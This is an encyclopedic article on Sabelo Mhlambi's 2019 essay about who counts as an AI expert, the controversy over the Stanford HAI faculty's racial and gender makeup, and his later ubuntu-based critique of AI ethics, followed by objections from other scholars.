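# Sabelo Mhlambi's essay "God in the Image of White Men"

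## The dispute in early 2019 over who counted as an AI expert

*God in the image of white men*, subtitled "Creation myths, power asymmetries and AI", is a March 2019 essay by Sabelo Mhlambi, a computer scientist who was then a fellow of the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University's research center on the internet and society. Mhlambi published the essay on his own website, and the Center quoted a passage from it in an announcement. He argues that the belief in a single homogeneous group of AI experts is a myth, and that people from marginalized communities (groups without influence over the institutions that affect them) should lead decisions about AI systems that govern human affairs.

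### Mhlambi's career

Mhlambi builds software and writes about its ethics. The South African technology news site ITWeb reported in a profile that he spoke isiZulu and northern isiNdebele, was born to South African-Zimbabwean parents, and had lived in the United States for twenty years. Besides his Berkman Klein post, he held a fellowship in technology and human rights at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy and had founded Bantucracy, a technology policy organization.

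In January 2021 Mhlambi released Bhala, a free spellchecker and Android keyboard. It supported six Bantu languages used by about 150 million people in southern Africa, according to the news item *Bantu language spellchecker, Android keyboard launched*. His reasons for building it bear on the essay's question of whose knowledge counts. He told ITWeb that the big technology companies saw no commercial value in African languages, and that nobody should have to know English to use the internet. He paid for the work himself and said that Bhala would never commercialize its users' data.

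Mhlambi's profile at Stanford University's Center for Comparative Studies in Race and Ethnicity, *Sabelo Mhlambi*, lists him as a 2021 practitioner fellow of the university's Digital Civil Society Lab, with a project on AI policy and digital infrastructure in sub-Saharan Africa. Bhala has since become an AI startup that applies natural language processing (software that handles human language) to African languages and African visual languages, and his undated Berkman Klein Center biography introduces him first as its founder. According to the biography, he has also helped advise African governments on AI policy, though it does not name them.

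### Creation myths, power asymmetries and coloniality

Creation myths, stories of how the world or humanity came to be, often also justify who holds authority now. Bronisław Malinowski (1926), in *Myth in Primitive Psychology*, treated that second use as the main one. He was an anthropologist who had done fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands, northeast of New Guinea, and he argued that an origin myth there served as a "charter", a precedent people appealed to when defending a rule, a rank or a right. He held that these myths explained nothing, rejecting the view, common in his day, that myths were early attempts at explanation.

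Land is his clearest case. The islanders held that humanity first lived underground, where people already had clans, ranks and property. Typically, a sister who headed the family and a brother who guarded her came up through a particular hole, which might be a grotto, a spring or a heap of stones, and took possession of the land around it. Only the sister's descendants through the female line had rights to the local territory, fishing grounds and crafts. Villagers would show visitors the spot and cite the story in quarrels over land or fishing. Even a community that had lost a war and fled kept its claim, and could return and rebuild after a peace ceremony.

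The highest-ranking lineage, the Tabalu, was an awkward exception to the principle, because it ruled a number of villages where none of its ancestors had emerged from the ground. Malinowski worked out that Tabalu women had married local headmen, their high-born sons had stayed on instead of returning to their mothers' village, and the headmen's rightful heirs had not dared object. The newcomers had no title to these villages under the islanders' own rule, so the islanders had further stories to justify the Tabalu's position. In one, two Tabalu sisters arrive at the future capital, and the local woman who holds its magic and its rights welcomes them. Malinowski thought such episodes were obviously invented for this purpose. He concluded that myth serves this function especially where people differ greatly in rank and power.

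Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, applies the idea to AI. Her examples of Silicon Valley origin stories include the lore around AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 started the current era of deep learning. She argues that founders who cast themselves as visionary disruptors use these stories to charter their own authority. The comparison is loose, because a Trobriand villager could defend a field by citing a myth, but nobody acquires a legal right to govern AI by having been present at a breakthrough. Any advantage the story gives is informal, affecting who gets invited, funded and believed, and someone would have to show it case by case. Schmer-Galunder also acknowledges that anthropology developed its most influential concepts largely in the service of colonial administration.

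This sense of "myth" differs from the everyday one. In the passage that the Berkman Klein Center quoted, Mhlambi calls the homogeneity of expertise "simply a myth", which in ordinary English means a false belief. Counterexamples refute a false belief, but they may do much less to a charter, which people hold on to because it settles who gets to decide.

The subtitle's other term, power asymmetry, means a lasting inequality between those who decide about a system and those who live with its decisions. Examples occur in automated decision making, where software decides or largely decides matters such as loans, hiring or policing. Someone denied a loan by a bank's software had no say in which data it uses or what it treats as a good risk. In a later interview, Stanford HAI's *The Movement to Decolonize AI* (2022), Mhlambi traced the inequality to a point before any software exists, saying that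 designers choose which problems AI will address and funders choose which systems get built. If western-educated engineers hold the skill and Silicon Valley investors hold the capital, their views determine both choices for people in other countries who never took part.

In the same interview, Mhlambi described AI as the latest in a line of respected sources of truth, after the Greek oracles, Christianity and philosophical rationality. He said Europeans had used religion and then reason to justify who should rule and who should own what, and that a company can now use a machine's output to justify refusing someone a job. This argument is close to Malinowski's idea of a charter. But the interview took place three years after the essay, so it is better evidence of how Mhlambi's thinking developed than of what he wrote in 2019.

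Coloniality refers to patterns of power and knowledge that began under colonial rule and persist after it ends, in trade, schooling and ideas about whose reasoning is sound. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) draws on the sociologist Aníbal Quijano's "coloniality of power" and applies it to the claim that AI is universal. Mohamed, Png and Isaac had already proposed decolonial theory as a source of foresight for AI developers in *Decolonial AI* (2020), arguing that the history of colonial power helps explain present patterns. Mhlambi points out that after African countries became independent, foreign companies kept extracting raw materials and selling back finished goods, so the profitable part of the work stayed abroad. He sees the same arrangement in AI, with data as the raw material.

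The passage the Center quoted from the 2019 essay does not contain the word "coloniality", and Mhlambi's later account of colonialism does not quite fit the essay's title. By 2022 he was saying that colonization had been a financial decision and "never about race or domination per se". Racism, in this account, arose afterwards to justify the greed, which would make white men the beneficiaries of a justification with commercial origins.

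### Stanford's new institute and the faculty counts

The essay appeared in the same month as a public argument over a new institute at Stanford and who counted as an AI expert. In the quoted passage, Mhlambi addresses "well intentioned people and institutions" without naming any, so the Stanford argument is context for the essay, but nothing in the passage shows that it was the target.

Stanford launched the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) on March 18, 2019, the date of Conley's *Stanford launches new Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The institute interviewed Mhlambi three years later. Its leaders were John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former provost, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had directed the university's AI laboratory. Campus Technology (2019) reported that 200 faculty from across the university were participating and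 that the institute planned to hire 20 more. Quartz's *Stanford’s new AI institute is inadvertently showcasing one of tech’s biggest problems* gave the fundraising goal as $1 billion.

The institute's mission statement set a demanding standard by saying that the creators and designers of AI "must be broadly representative of humanity". Li said much the same in Stanford HAI's *Stanford’s New Institute Will Unite Humanities and Computer Science* (2019), which began by counting the years since John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence". The university's announcement, Adams's *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, also presented HAI as building on a tradition of leadership in the field. One could call both texts small charters in Malinowski's sense, since they use a story about AI's past to support a present claim to guide it, though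 most universities introduce new institutes in this way.

On Thursday, March 21, cybersecurity executive Chad Loder posted on Twitter that the institute listed 121 faculty members and that none of them was Black. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reproduced the post. Quartz reported that more than 100 of the 121 faculty initially announced appeared to be white and that a majority were male. Gizmodo, a technology site, did its own count for *Stanford’s New Institute to Ensure AI Is ‘Representative of Humanity’ Mostly Staffed...* and found 72 white men among 114 people, or 63 percent. By the following Monday, the trade publication AI Business had also covered the gender imbalance, in *Stanford's New AI Institute Criticized For Lack Of Gender Balance* (2019).

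The two outlets' figures are closer than they look, because Quartz counted white people of either sex and Gizmodo counted only white men. By Quartz's count, at least 83 percent of the faculty appeared white. The same share of Gizmodo's 114 people would be about 95, made up of the 72 white men Gizmodo counted and about 23 white women. That is roughly consistent with Quartz's remark that most of the faculty were male.

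The totals are harder to reconcile. Gizmodo's was seven lower than Quartz's, and neither outlet said how it had drawn up its list. After Gizmodo contacted Stanford on the Thursday morning, the name of Juliana Bidadanure appeared on the site. She was an assistant professor of philosophy who had spoken at the opening event but was missing from an archived copy of the page. An added name cannot explain a lower total, however. Campus Technology's 200 participants were presumably a wider group than the people named on the website. Quartz judged race by appearance and Gizmodo did not say how it judged, so either count could be off by a few people, though that would not change the general picture.

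Stanford did not contest the criticism. HAI told Gizmodo on March 22 that "we're not where we should be" and that diversity was a top priority in recruiting 20 new faculty and awarding seed grants. It added that AI4All, a nonprofit that brings students from under-represented backgrounds into AI, had started at Stanford. A spokesperson told Quartz that the problem would take years to fix. Stanford also said that a woman had co-founded the institute and that women made up 30 percent of its leadership.

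The critics and the institute were partly measuring different things. Stanford cited "diversity of thought" in its announcement, and the institute did span many disciplines, from medicine and law to the arts, while the critics counted race and sex. A faculty can do well on only one of these measures, but an institute whose mission statement is about representing humanity can reasonably be judged by the critics' measure. It can arguably be held to a harder one too, since a Stanford faculty that matched the United States population exactly might still include no one who knew how a lending algorithm behaves in Harare.

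Stanford treated the imbalance mainly as a supply problem, because the field has too few people from under-represented groups and universities must train and recruit more. Some figures support this. Fewer than 20 percent of AI professors were women, according to figures Quartz cited, and AI Now Institute's *Why AI’s diversity crisis matters and how to tackle it* puts Black employees at 2.5 percent of Google's workforce and 4 percent at Facebook and Microsoft in 2019. An institute recruiting only from that pool would end up lopsided without anyone intending it, but HAI was also recruiting from other fields. Stanford's president, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, had promised to put humanists and social scientists alongside AI developers, and a shortage of Black computer scientists does not explain why the list had no Black scholars of law, medicine or history.

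Others objected that the experts already existed and that institutions had overlooked them. Rumman Chowdhury, who led work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, told Quartz that she worried about the "erasure" of the women, and women of color in particular, who had built the field of AI ethics before it became fashionable. Quartz listed several such people, including Joy Buolamwini, whose tests at the MIT Media Lab had shown that facial recognition was markedly worse at identifying people of color, and Timnit Gebru and Rediet Abebe, who founded the group Black in AI. At a talk in Berkeley that same week, which Gizmodo covered, Safiya Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, recalled that in 2010 she had struggled to find academics willing to sit on a dissertation committee and endorse the idea that algorithms can discriminate. The prevailing view then was that code is just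 math. A scholar who cannot assemble a committee does not get a doctorate, and without one she is unlikely to appear on a university's list of AI faculty. Mhlambi also argued that there were already many experts from marginalized communities "both willing and able" to describe their experience, and that they lacked support.

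## What the March 2019 essay argues

The remark about willing and able experts comes from a four-sentence passage by Mhlambi in the Berkman Klein Center's notice. The full essay no longer seems to be available on his website, so any account of its argument has to rely on the notice, including the Center's one-sentence summary.

Mhlambi complains that there is no urgency about addressing "algorithmic injustices", which fall disproportionately on marginalized communities, or about diversifying the people and institutions that lead the discussion of AI ethics and governance. He presumably thinks the narrow leadership causes the neglect, though he does not say so. He then calls on everyone with a conscience to work to remove inequality "and the myths that perpetuate it", and tells well-intentioned institutions that experts from marginalized communities "can lead a path forward" if they are supported.

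"Can lead" is a claim about ability. The Center's summary goes further, describing Mhlambi as putting marginalized voices at the forefront of decisions "at every step of the way", especially for AI that mediates human affairs. The notice ends by mentioning marginalized people "leading the conversation on dismantling inequality", but this line is outside the quotation marks and may be his or the Center's. Leading a conversation about inequality is a much smaller job than deciding how a bank's lending software works. The demand that marginalized people lead at every stage therefore combines Mhlambi's words with the Center's. It is still the version worth testing, because few people would object to the weaker ones.

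The title reverses the line in Genesis in which God makes humans in his own image. The quoted sentences don't mention God, creation or white men, so any reading of the title is interpretation. White men might be the creators and AI the god, built to resemble them and then obeyed. Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge later made a similar argument, that Western culture imagines intelligent machines as white. Or the title might refer to Europeans' habit of picturing God as a white man, which gave white men authority, as AI expertise does now. The quoted passage fits the second reading better because it is about who counts as an expert, not what the machines are like. Mhlambi's comparison of AI with religion in a 2022 interview with Stanford HAI fits both.

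Mhlambi wants to remove the myths that sustain inequality, but the only remedy in the quoted sentences is different experts. Changing the experts may not solve the problem if it lies partly in the origin story. Schmer-Galunder argues that origin stories differ in how they relate creators to their creation and to authority, and she points to alternatives such as Afrofuturism, which imagines technology as a means of liberation, and indigenous futurism, which ties making things to obligations across generations.

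### The steps of the argument

Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. A narrow group of people and institutions shapes the ethics and governance of AI.
2. That group's supposed monopoly of expertise is a myth.
3. Capable experts from marginalized communities exist.
4. The people whom AI harms should therefore lead at every stage of decision.

The first three are factual claims, and the second follows from the third, because a single competent outsider is enough to break a monopoly.

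There is decent evidence, including the Stanford faculty list, that the group was narrow. The opinion article *AI ethics groups are repeating one of society’s classic mistakes* criticized AI ethics councils and advisory boards for drawing most of their members from Europe and the United States. The passage *Paradoxically, the marginalized are largely missing from a conversation*, from an article published by the research institute Data & Society, described experts who met to plan the inclusion of marginalized groups without consulting them. *A feeling for the algorithm* (Stinson and Vlaad, 2024) cites a 2019 report in which women made up 10 to 15 percent of AI researchers at major firms. That figure describes the people who build AI, who overlap only partly with those who write its ethical guidelines.

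AI experts can disagree fiercely and still be a narrow group. Schmer-Galunder points out that people who expect AI to cause human extinction and people who want to speed up its development both assume that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do) is inevitable.

Capable outsiders exist, since researchers such as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru were already well known in 2019, but it is less clear whether there are enough of them. A handful of people can show that there is no monopoly, but they cannot lead every decision about systems that score loans, rank job applicants or direct police patrols.

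The last step is moral, so counting council members cannot establish it. It needs a principle, such as that the people who bear the consequences of a decision have the best claim to make it. Mhlambi's appeal to conscience does not quite supply one, because someone could accept a duty to remove inequality and still think a competent regulator would do it faster. Stinson and Vlaad also doubt that moral appeals persuade AI practitioners, who they think mostly do not share the values behind them. They argue instead that diverse teams know more. If they are right, part of Mhlambi's case can stand without the moral principle.

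### From being harmed to having expertise

The phrase "experts from marginalized communities" could refer to trained specialists or to people whose expertise comes from experiencing harm. Gebru is a computer scientist and qualifies as an expert on that basis alone. A market trader whom a bank has turned down is an expert on lending software only if the refusal taught her something about it. Mhlambi describes his experts as able to "articulate their experiences", which suggests that he counts experience itself as expertise. If so, he has to show how suffering a harm leads to understanding it, since people often suffer harms they cannot explain.

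Stinson and Vlaad offer the best support for this step. They distinguish technical expertise, which people acquire by study or practice, from standpoint expertise, which people acquire by living in a particular position relative to those with power. They also borrow a distinction from the sociologists of science Harry Collins and Robert Evans. Someone with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, while someone with interactional expertise knows its language well enough to talk to those who do. When people with different kinds of expertise work together, the group can learn things that none of its members knew. Stinson and Vlaad call this "emergent expertise".

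Stinson and Vlaad's main historical case is AIDS research in the late 1980s. Gay activists knew how the disease was spreading in their communities and what patients needed. They taught themselves the medical vocabulary, attended specialist conferences and joined existing disputes among researchers. Drug trials followed what Stinson and Vlaad call a "fastidious" model, with rigid standards and tightly controlled variables. The activists pressed for a "pragmatic" model that gave priority to getting treatments to people who were dying. The new kind of trial needed both the physicians' and the activists' knowledge.

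A simpler case is the automatic soap dispenser in a video that spread on Twitter in 2017. It gives soap to a white man but not to a Black man, until he holds a white paper towel under the sensor. Stinson and Vlaad imagine an engineer who knows light sensors working with a person of color who has noticed how often such services assume white users. Together they would have caught the fault. But as some people replied on Twitter, so would anyone who had thought to test the device on darker skin, and Stinson and Vlaad concede that a single engineer with both kinds of knowledge could have caught it. The case does explain well why nobody ran the test. Computer scientists often test their programs on themselves first, and the three most cited papers on face recognition all use their authors' own faces as test images.

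Airport body scanners are harder to fix by testing. In *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, Costanza-Chock uses the scanners to argue that AI designers need embodied knowledge, which people gain from living in a particular body. Stinson and Vlaad explain that before a scan, a security officer presses a pink or blue button according to the traveler's apparent sex, and the software compares the body with a female or male model. Many trans travelers set off an alert whichever button the officer presses. They discovered this pattern by comparing experiences, but to understand it fully they also had to learn about the buttons from airport security workers.

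Stinson and Vlaad set four conditions for emergent expertise in a group: some members must have relevant technical expertise, some must have relevant standpoint expertise, some must have a measure of both, and members with different expertise must talk to each other. Even then, emergent expertise is not guaranteed. Belonging to a marginalized group does not automatically bring insight, because a standpoint comes from reflecting on experience. They cite an experiment in which Cowgill and colleagues (2020) found no evidence that female or minority programmers wrote less biased algorithms than others did. Different demographic groups did have different biases, so the errors in a mixed team were less likely to coincide, which is a good reason to mix a team but not to put any one group in charge of it.

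The simulations they discuss support the same conclusion. Hong and Page (2004) found that teams of randomly chosen problem solvers did better on average than teams of the best individuals. Grim and colleagues (2019) later found that when the best individuals have skills that carry over to related problems, teams of experts do better on some problems.

Emergent expertise thus doesn't fully support the essay's argument. It belongs to the whole group, and the AIDS activists changed the trials by working with physicians, not by taking charge of the trials. Being marginalized in general also doesn't qualify someone to speak about a particular harm. Stinson and Vlaad mention the argument that murders of trans women in the United States often have more to do with the oppression of sex workers, in which case the relevant standpoint is a sex worker's. They come closest to endorsing leadership when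 they discuss technologies that consolidate power, where they think a team may need a critical mass of people from outside the dominant group because lone voices will go unheard.

### Inclusion without authority

Better knowledge does not redistribute power by itself. An institution can hire experts from marginalized communities and listen to them politely without changing what it does. Stinson and Vlaad describe token hires, whose presence deflects criticism from the institution but who have no allies and no power to change it. Signers of a coalition letter hosted by Free Press, an American media advocacy group, complained that they remained marginalized in consultations about the risks of new technology because they talked about present dangers rather than "science fiction".

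Consultation can even deepen the inequality that its organizers hope to reduce if participants are not paid. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings technology companies together with researchers and advocacy groups, warns that companies have long expected marginalized communities to give their time and labor for free.

Mhlambi can reply that he asked for leadership, which includes the power to refuse, set the terms and overrule, none of which people have when they are only consulted. He also made it a condition that the experts receive "the necessary support." *Continuous Subject-in-the-Loop Integration* (2020), a paper on centering AI on marginalized communities, similarly argues that vision and will cannot counterbalance entrenched interests unless people also have resources and expertise.

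The reply answers the objection about tokens but doesn't explain how anyone would come to hold this authority. Mhlambi addresses well-meaning institutions and tells them what they "must understand". If they hold the power, he is asking them to give some of it up because they have understood, but an institution that doesn't want to lose power may understand and still refuse. In a later seminar summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Mhlambi traced the asymmetry of power to the extraction of data, and a more diverse ethics board would not change who owns the data.

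Protest from outside is another route, which can sometimes stop a system but is a poor way to design one. *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) described tenants' groups that opposed facial recognition in housing, and Latinx activists and students who protested against technology companies' contracts with military and border agencies. These groups did not need a seat on an advisory board to demand a halt to systems they considered dangerous.

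### A loan-scoring system, stage by stage

In an invented example, a bank in Harare wants software to score loan applications from market traders, who deal mostly in cash. Ordinarily the bank's managers would decide to build it themselves, perhaps because assessing small loans by hand costs too much. Merely including the traders might mean surveying them after the bank has signed a contract with a supplier. If the traders' representatives led instead, they could say at the outset that the real obstacle is the bank's demand for collateral, and that software would not help.

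The next stage concerns the data. The bank has repayment records only for people it has lent to, so the traders it always refused are missing. A trader might know that late payments are normal in the month when school fees fall due, or that a savings club's records show who is reliable. An engineer would probably not think to look there, but of the two, only the engineer can tell whether the club's records improve the predictions. This is emergent expertise in Stinson and Vlaad's sense, and at this stage whether the two talk to each other matters more than who is in charge.

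The cutoff score is different because no amount of knowledge can determine it. Suppose 1,000 traders apply. With a strict cutoff, the bank approves 300 and 15 of them (5 percent) default. With a looser one, it approves 500 and 40 (8 percent) default. The looser cutoff gives loans to 175 more people who repay and 25 more who do not. Managers looking only at profit would compare the interest from the 175 with the losses on the 25. Traders might care more about the 175 whom the strict cutoff excludes, or about what a default does to a family that has pledged its stock. They might well disagree, and then somebody has to decide which of them speaks for the rest. An expert from a marginalized community whom the bank picked and the traders cannot remove has authority over them without being answerable to them.

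Once the system is running, inclusion might amount to a complaints line, while authority would mean the power to reverse a refusal or suspend the software. All of this takes time. Mhlambi accepted the delay in a 2020 interview about building AI, telling David Weinberger of the Berkman Klein Center community that a process that seeks fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow. But that's fine" (Berkman Klein Center, 2020). The delay is a problem for a trader who needs stock this month, particularly if the alternative in the meantime is a loan officer with his own prejudices.

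Traders who control the scoring rules are also limited because they do not control the bank's money. A bank that dislikes the rules can lend to someone else. For the traders to have authority over that choice too, someone would have to regulate the bank, or the traders would need their own lender.

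## From the essay to the 2020 paper on ubuntu and personhood

In the quoted part of the 2019 essay, Mhlambi objects that experts from marginalized communities lack support, but he does not explain why institutions overlook them. By July 2020 he had something like an explanation, arguing that Western thought had defined a person as a rational being and then judged many people to be less than fully rational.

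His alternative was ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which one becomes a person through relations with other people. He was already recommending it at a world congress of librarians in August 2019, five months after the essay. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ethical Implications of AI and Ubuntu as an Intervention* (2019), he told the congress that society needs standards as AI automates more human action, and he used ubuntu to derive guidelines for building tools.

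In May 2020 he discussed the idea with David Weinberger. The Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* (2020) quotes him as saying that developers should focus on the dignity of everyone their AI affects. According to a summary of the interview in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, AI developers usually look for a "ground truth", the correct answer that their data supposedly contain, whereas under ubuntu they would take a system's purpose from the community's values. For example, a lender can find the ground truth about whether a borrower repaid on time in repayment records, but deciding whether to forgive a late payment in the month when school fees fall due requires a judgment about values.

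### Rationality as the measure of a person

*From Rationality to Relationality* appeared in 2020 in a discussion series of Harvard's Carr Center. Mhlambi begins by asking what the measure of personhood is, meaning what gives someone the standing of a person. The traditional Western answer is rationality. He says this answer always excluded some people, because Enlightenment-era thinking about race and sex denied them full person status and kept them out of economic and political life. He argues that AI "has depended on" the same view, which set the model for how machines should approach the world, so he is not surprised that the AI industry reproduces the old exclusions.

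The argument is weakest where it moves from philosophy to machines. AI researchers often describe their goal as building rational agents, by which they usually mean systems that choose whichever action scores best on a given measure. Someone can write a chess program that is rational in this sense without holding any view about which humans are persons. Mhlambi also explains biased results more simply, by saying that machine learning imitates discriminatory patterns in its input data. If a bank refused loans to women for decades, software trained on its records will learn to refuse them too, whatever the programmers believe about personhood.

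Rationality better explains why people accept the results. Mhlambi argues that machines' apparent rationality hides the imitation and makes social inequality seem a minor cause of the harm. An experimenter could test part of this by showing people the same loan refusal, attributed once to software and once to a bank clerk, and asking which seems fairer. In a later interview, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?* (2021), he said that AI systems "will always reproduce the inequities" unless people examine how historic systems of inequality persist.

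### How people lose and regain personhood

Mhlambi replaces rationality with relationality, the view that relations to others make someone a person, rather than a private capacity such as reason. Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, describes rationality as a quality that an individual has, and personhood under ubuntu as a state that people maintain through how they treat their community. On this view, an incomplete person becomes complete by serving the community.

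Mhlambi divides the word "ubuntu" into "ubu", which indicates a state of being and becoming, and "ntu", which suggests continuously becoming a person. Accel AI's *Introduction to Ubuntu Collectivism Theory Applied to AI Ethics* (2022) quotes a saying from the paper about a man who passed a hut that others were building "and did not tie a knot", meaning that he was unhelpful and so lacked ubuntu.

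Because personhood depends on conduct, people can lose it. Wright lists social progress, social harmony and human dignity as three interdependent pillars by which the community judges them. People say "akumu-Ntu lowo", meaning "not a person", of someone who commits a crime against any of these. The offender is still biologically human and can regain personhood.

This is awkward for Mhlambi, who objects to the rationality standard because it allowed some people to declare others less than full persons. But he can reasonably answer that the old standard excluded people for their race or sex, which they couldn't change, while under ubuntu, people are judged by what they do and can return.

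How good the answer is depends on who speaks for the community. Elders might see a woman who refuses to serve her husband's family as disturbing social harmony. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) credits Mensah and van Wynsberghe with confronting this problem. They hold that patriarchal readings of ubuntu can reproduce marginalization, and they use African feminist ethics to rework ubuntu.

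Suppose a lender's software tells the members of a savings club whenever one of them falls behind on a loan. The others can help her catch up, which serves harmony and perhaps progress, but she may find the exposure humiliating. Mhlambi's pillar of human dignity ought to protect her. However, Anthony Oyowe argues, against a version of ubuntu by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, that a theory cannot treat communal harmony as the most fundamental value and still ground individual rights. Mhlambi does not rank harmony first among his three pillars, but he then needs a rule for cases where they conflict.

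Wright also suggests that a machine could lose personhood by harming a community, which assumes that a machine could have personhood. According to a text from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, AI can't have personhood because it lacks "Ntu", the life force, even if it is intelligent and has relations with people. Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, asks what happens to human personhood when chatbots, which only simulate social life, mediate many everyday interactions. Mhlambi's case for regulating AI doesn't depend on whether machines can be persons, because it rests on what AI does to people.

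### The paper's critiques of AI

According to Wright, Mhlambi groups his complaints into five critiques of AI. Wright does not list them individually and focuses on surveillance capitalism and data coloniality.

Surveillance capitalism is the practice of observing as much human behavior as possible to predict and then manipulate it. Wright gives predictive policing as an example. The software treats a person as a set of data points, separate from the community, which takes away their dignity and weakens the individual and the community.

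Data coloniality is the use of data to create new social relations that follow colonialism's extractive pattern. Mhlambi compares technology companies to the colonizers of southern Africa. Britain's industrial revolution created a need for new markets, and colonizers justified their expansion in the name of progress. Technology companies now need new data for their algorithms and justify collecting it in the name of computing.

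According to the Berkman Klein Center's notice of the paper, the harms of AI, and of automated decision making in particular, are "in essence" violations of relational personhood as Mhlambi understands it. This claim is too strong for some cases. If software wrongly refuses a trader a loan, the trader cannot buy stock, and the harm is clear without a theory of personhood. The theory is more useful when the damage is spread across a group. Police software might predict each person's risk fairly accurately and still damage a neighborhood by sending so many patrols there that residents stop trusting the police and each other.

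### What changed between the two texts

| | 2019 essay | 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Who is excluded | Experts from marginalized communities | People whom Western thought denied full person status |
| What excludes them | The myth that AI expertise is homogeneous | The definition of a person as a rational being |
| Remedy | Support these experts so that they can lead | Govern AI by ubuntu, with relations as the mark of a person |

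The essay is about who has expertise, while the paper is about what a person is. One can accept either argument without the other. A philosopher who thinks reason is what makes us persons can still want a wider range of people to make decisions about AI. A government could write ubuntu into its AI rules without consulting anyone from a marginalized community.

Wright's summary mentions that disproportionate representation in big technology companies leads to misunderstanding of marginalized people's experience, a point close to the essay's complaint. Mhlambi himself links the rationality standard to racism and sexism, and all three to AI. But the idea that institutions ignore the essay's experts *because* they see them as less rational is an inference.

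This is plausible. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses "testimonial injustice" for cases in which listeners believe a speaker less because of who the speaker is. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, applies the term to the neglect of African ethics in debates about AI, and it fits the essay's experts just as well. If an institution sees detachment as a sign of good reasoning, it may treat a person's account of being harmed as an anecdote, even when the account contains a sound analysis of the software.

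### Oracles, God, rationality and AI

Mhlambi came closest to connecting the two texts in his 2022 interview with Stanford HAI. He described a succession of trusted authorities from the Greek oracles to AI, which makes the God of the essay's title and the rationality of the paper two stages of one history. He attributed AI's power to its scale, automation, and the belief that it gives the rational and correct result. He said that pointing to the machine "almost frees us from responsibility".

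His remark in the interview that greed came before racism is hard to reconcile with the essay's title or the 2020 paper. According to the paper, the view of persons as rational beings "has shaped" Western economic structures, including colonialism's forced markets, whereas in the interview the economic motive comes before the ideas.

The remedy depends on which comes first. A better idea of the person might reduce the harm if a mistaken one causes it, but if the cause is profit, a company can praise ubuntu and keep extracting data. By 2022 Mhlambi was emphasizing the economic side. In a Stanford seminar summarized by Wright (2022) in *HAI Weekly Seminar Series*, he said that decolonization had to start with economic independence, and cited Ghana's first president, Kwame Nkrumah, who thought his country had achieved only political independence. In the interview he raised the possibility of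 breaking up the large technology companies or of African countries shutting them out.

He also extended the argument beyond race. Following the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe, he said that colonial injustices against Black people had become the prototype for oppression everywhere. His example was fingerprinting, which he said originated in South Africa to monitor the Black population and led to facial recognition. British officials were using fingerprints earlier in Bengal, which was also under colonial rule.

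Around the same time, Mhlambi and other scholars drafted the Decolonial AI Manyfesto. Its spelling suits an idea he mentions in the interview, that many worlds can exist in one. The drafters want historically marginalized groups to "decide and build their own dignified socio-technical futures". This goal is closer to the essay's demand for leadership than the 2020 paper is, and it partly avoids a weakness of the essay, its reliance on well-intentioned institutions to give up power. A community that builds its own tools doesn't need permission from those institutions, but it does need money. Mhlambi's example was Masakhane, a group of African researchers who build language software for African languages and were planning a fund for local developers.

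### Relational autonomy

Mhlambi returned to the philosophical argument in *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023), written with Tiribelli. They criticize the principle of autonomy that many AI ethics frameworks use. These frameworks understand autonomy as rational self-determination, in which an individual reasons about what to do and then does it. Mhlambi and Tiribelli argue that this overlooks many ways AI can undermine autonomy, especially harms connected to the legacy of colonization. They propose a relational version that accounts for the social conditions that shape people and their ability to decide. In a passage quoted in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, they say that relational AI would give users and communities more power over their online experiences.

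They draw on moral philosophy as well as ubuntu for this idea, so the contrast between a rational West and a relational Africa is less sharp than in the 2020 paper. They also say that no single framework could address the effects of colonization, because people experienced it so differently. In *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, Mollema disagrees. He thinks that local efforts share enough traits to support a general account, and that AI and digital capitalism are global and need a global response.

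### Is ubuntu clear enough to govern AI?

The main objection to Mhlambi's proposal comes from Yilma, who argues that ubuntu is too vague to guide developers and that African governments rarely use it. Writers on AI list its values as solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus, none of which is unique to Africa or specific enough for a developer to build from. Even the adage that a person is a person through others became the popular definition of ubuntu only in the early 1990s. Yilma also cites scholars who think industrialization and modernity have displaced the way of life in which ubuntu made sense.

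It is also unclear whether ubuntu belongs to the whole continent. Mhlambi called it "pan-African" at the librarians' congress in 2019, but according to Yilma, Mhlambi's 2020 paper acknowledges that it is salient mainly in southern Africa. Yilma doubts its influence even there. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 mentioned ubuntu, but the current one does not. According to the summary of Mhlambi's 2020 interview, ubuntu's restorative approach to justice helped "the country", presumably South Africa after apartheid, heal faster. But Yilma cites Gade (2017), who found that ubuntu played no significant role in the truth and reconciliation process.

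Yilma checked whether governments use ubuntu by reading the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, the only five that African countries had published in English. None of them mentions ubuntu by name. Egypt's charter on responsible AI is an interpretation of guidelines from bodies such as the OECD, and Ghana plans in its strategy to distribute international guidelines. Yilma sees an indirect trace of ubuntu in Benin's strategy, which lists "people, the planet, prosperity, peace" and solidarity among its key concepts. But the first four are also headings in the United Nations' 2030 development agenda, which seems a more likely source.

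Yilma's conclusion that no other national or continental initiative refers to ubuntu is too strong. The article quotes the African Union's 2024 strategy, which calls for ethical guidelines that respect "values such as Ubuntu, which respects collective community over individuality". Yilma replies that "respect" may only mean leaving those values alone. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights also named ubuntu among the values that states should consider when regulating AI.

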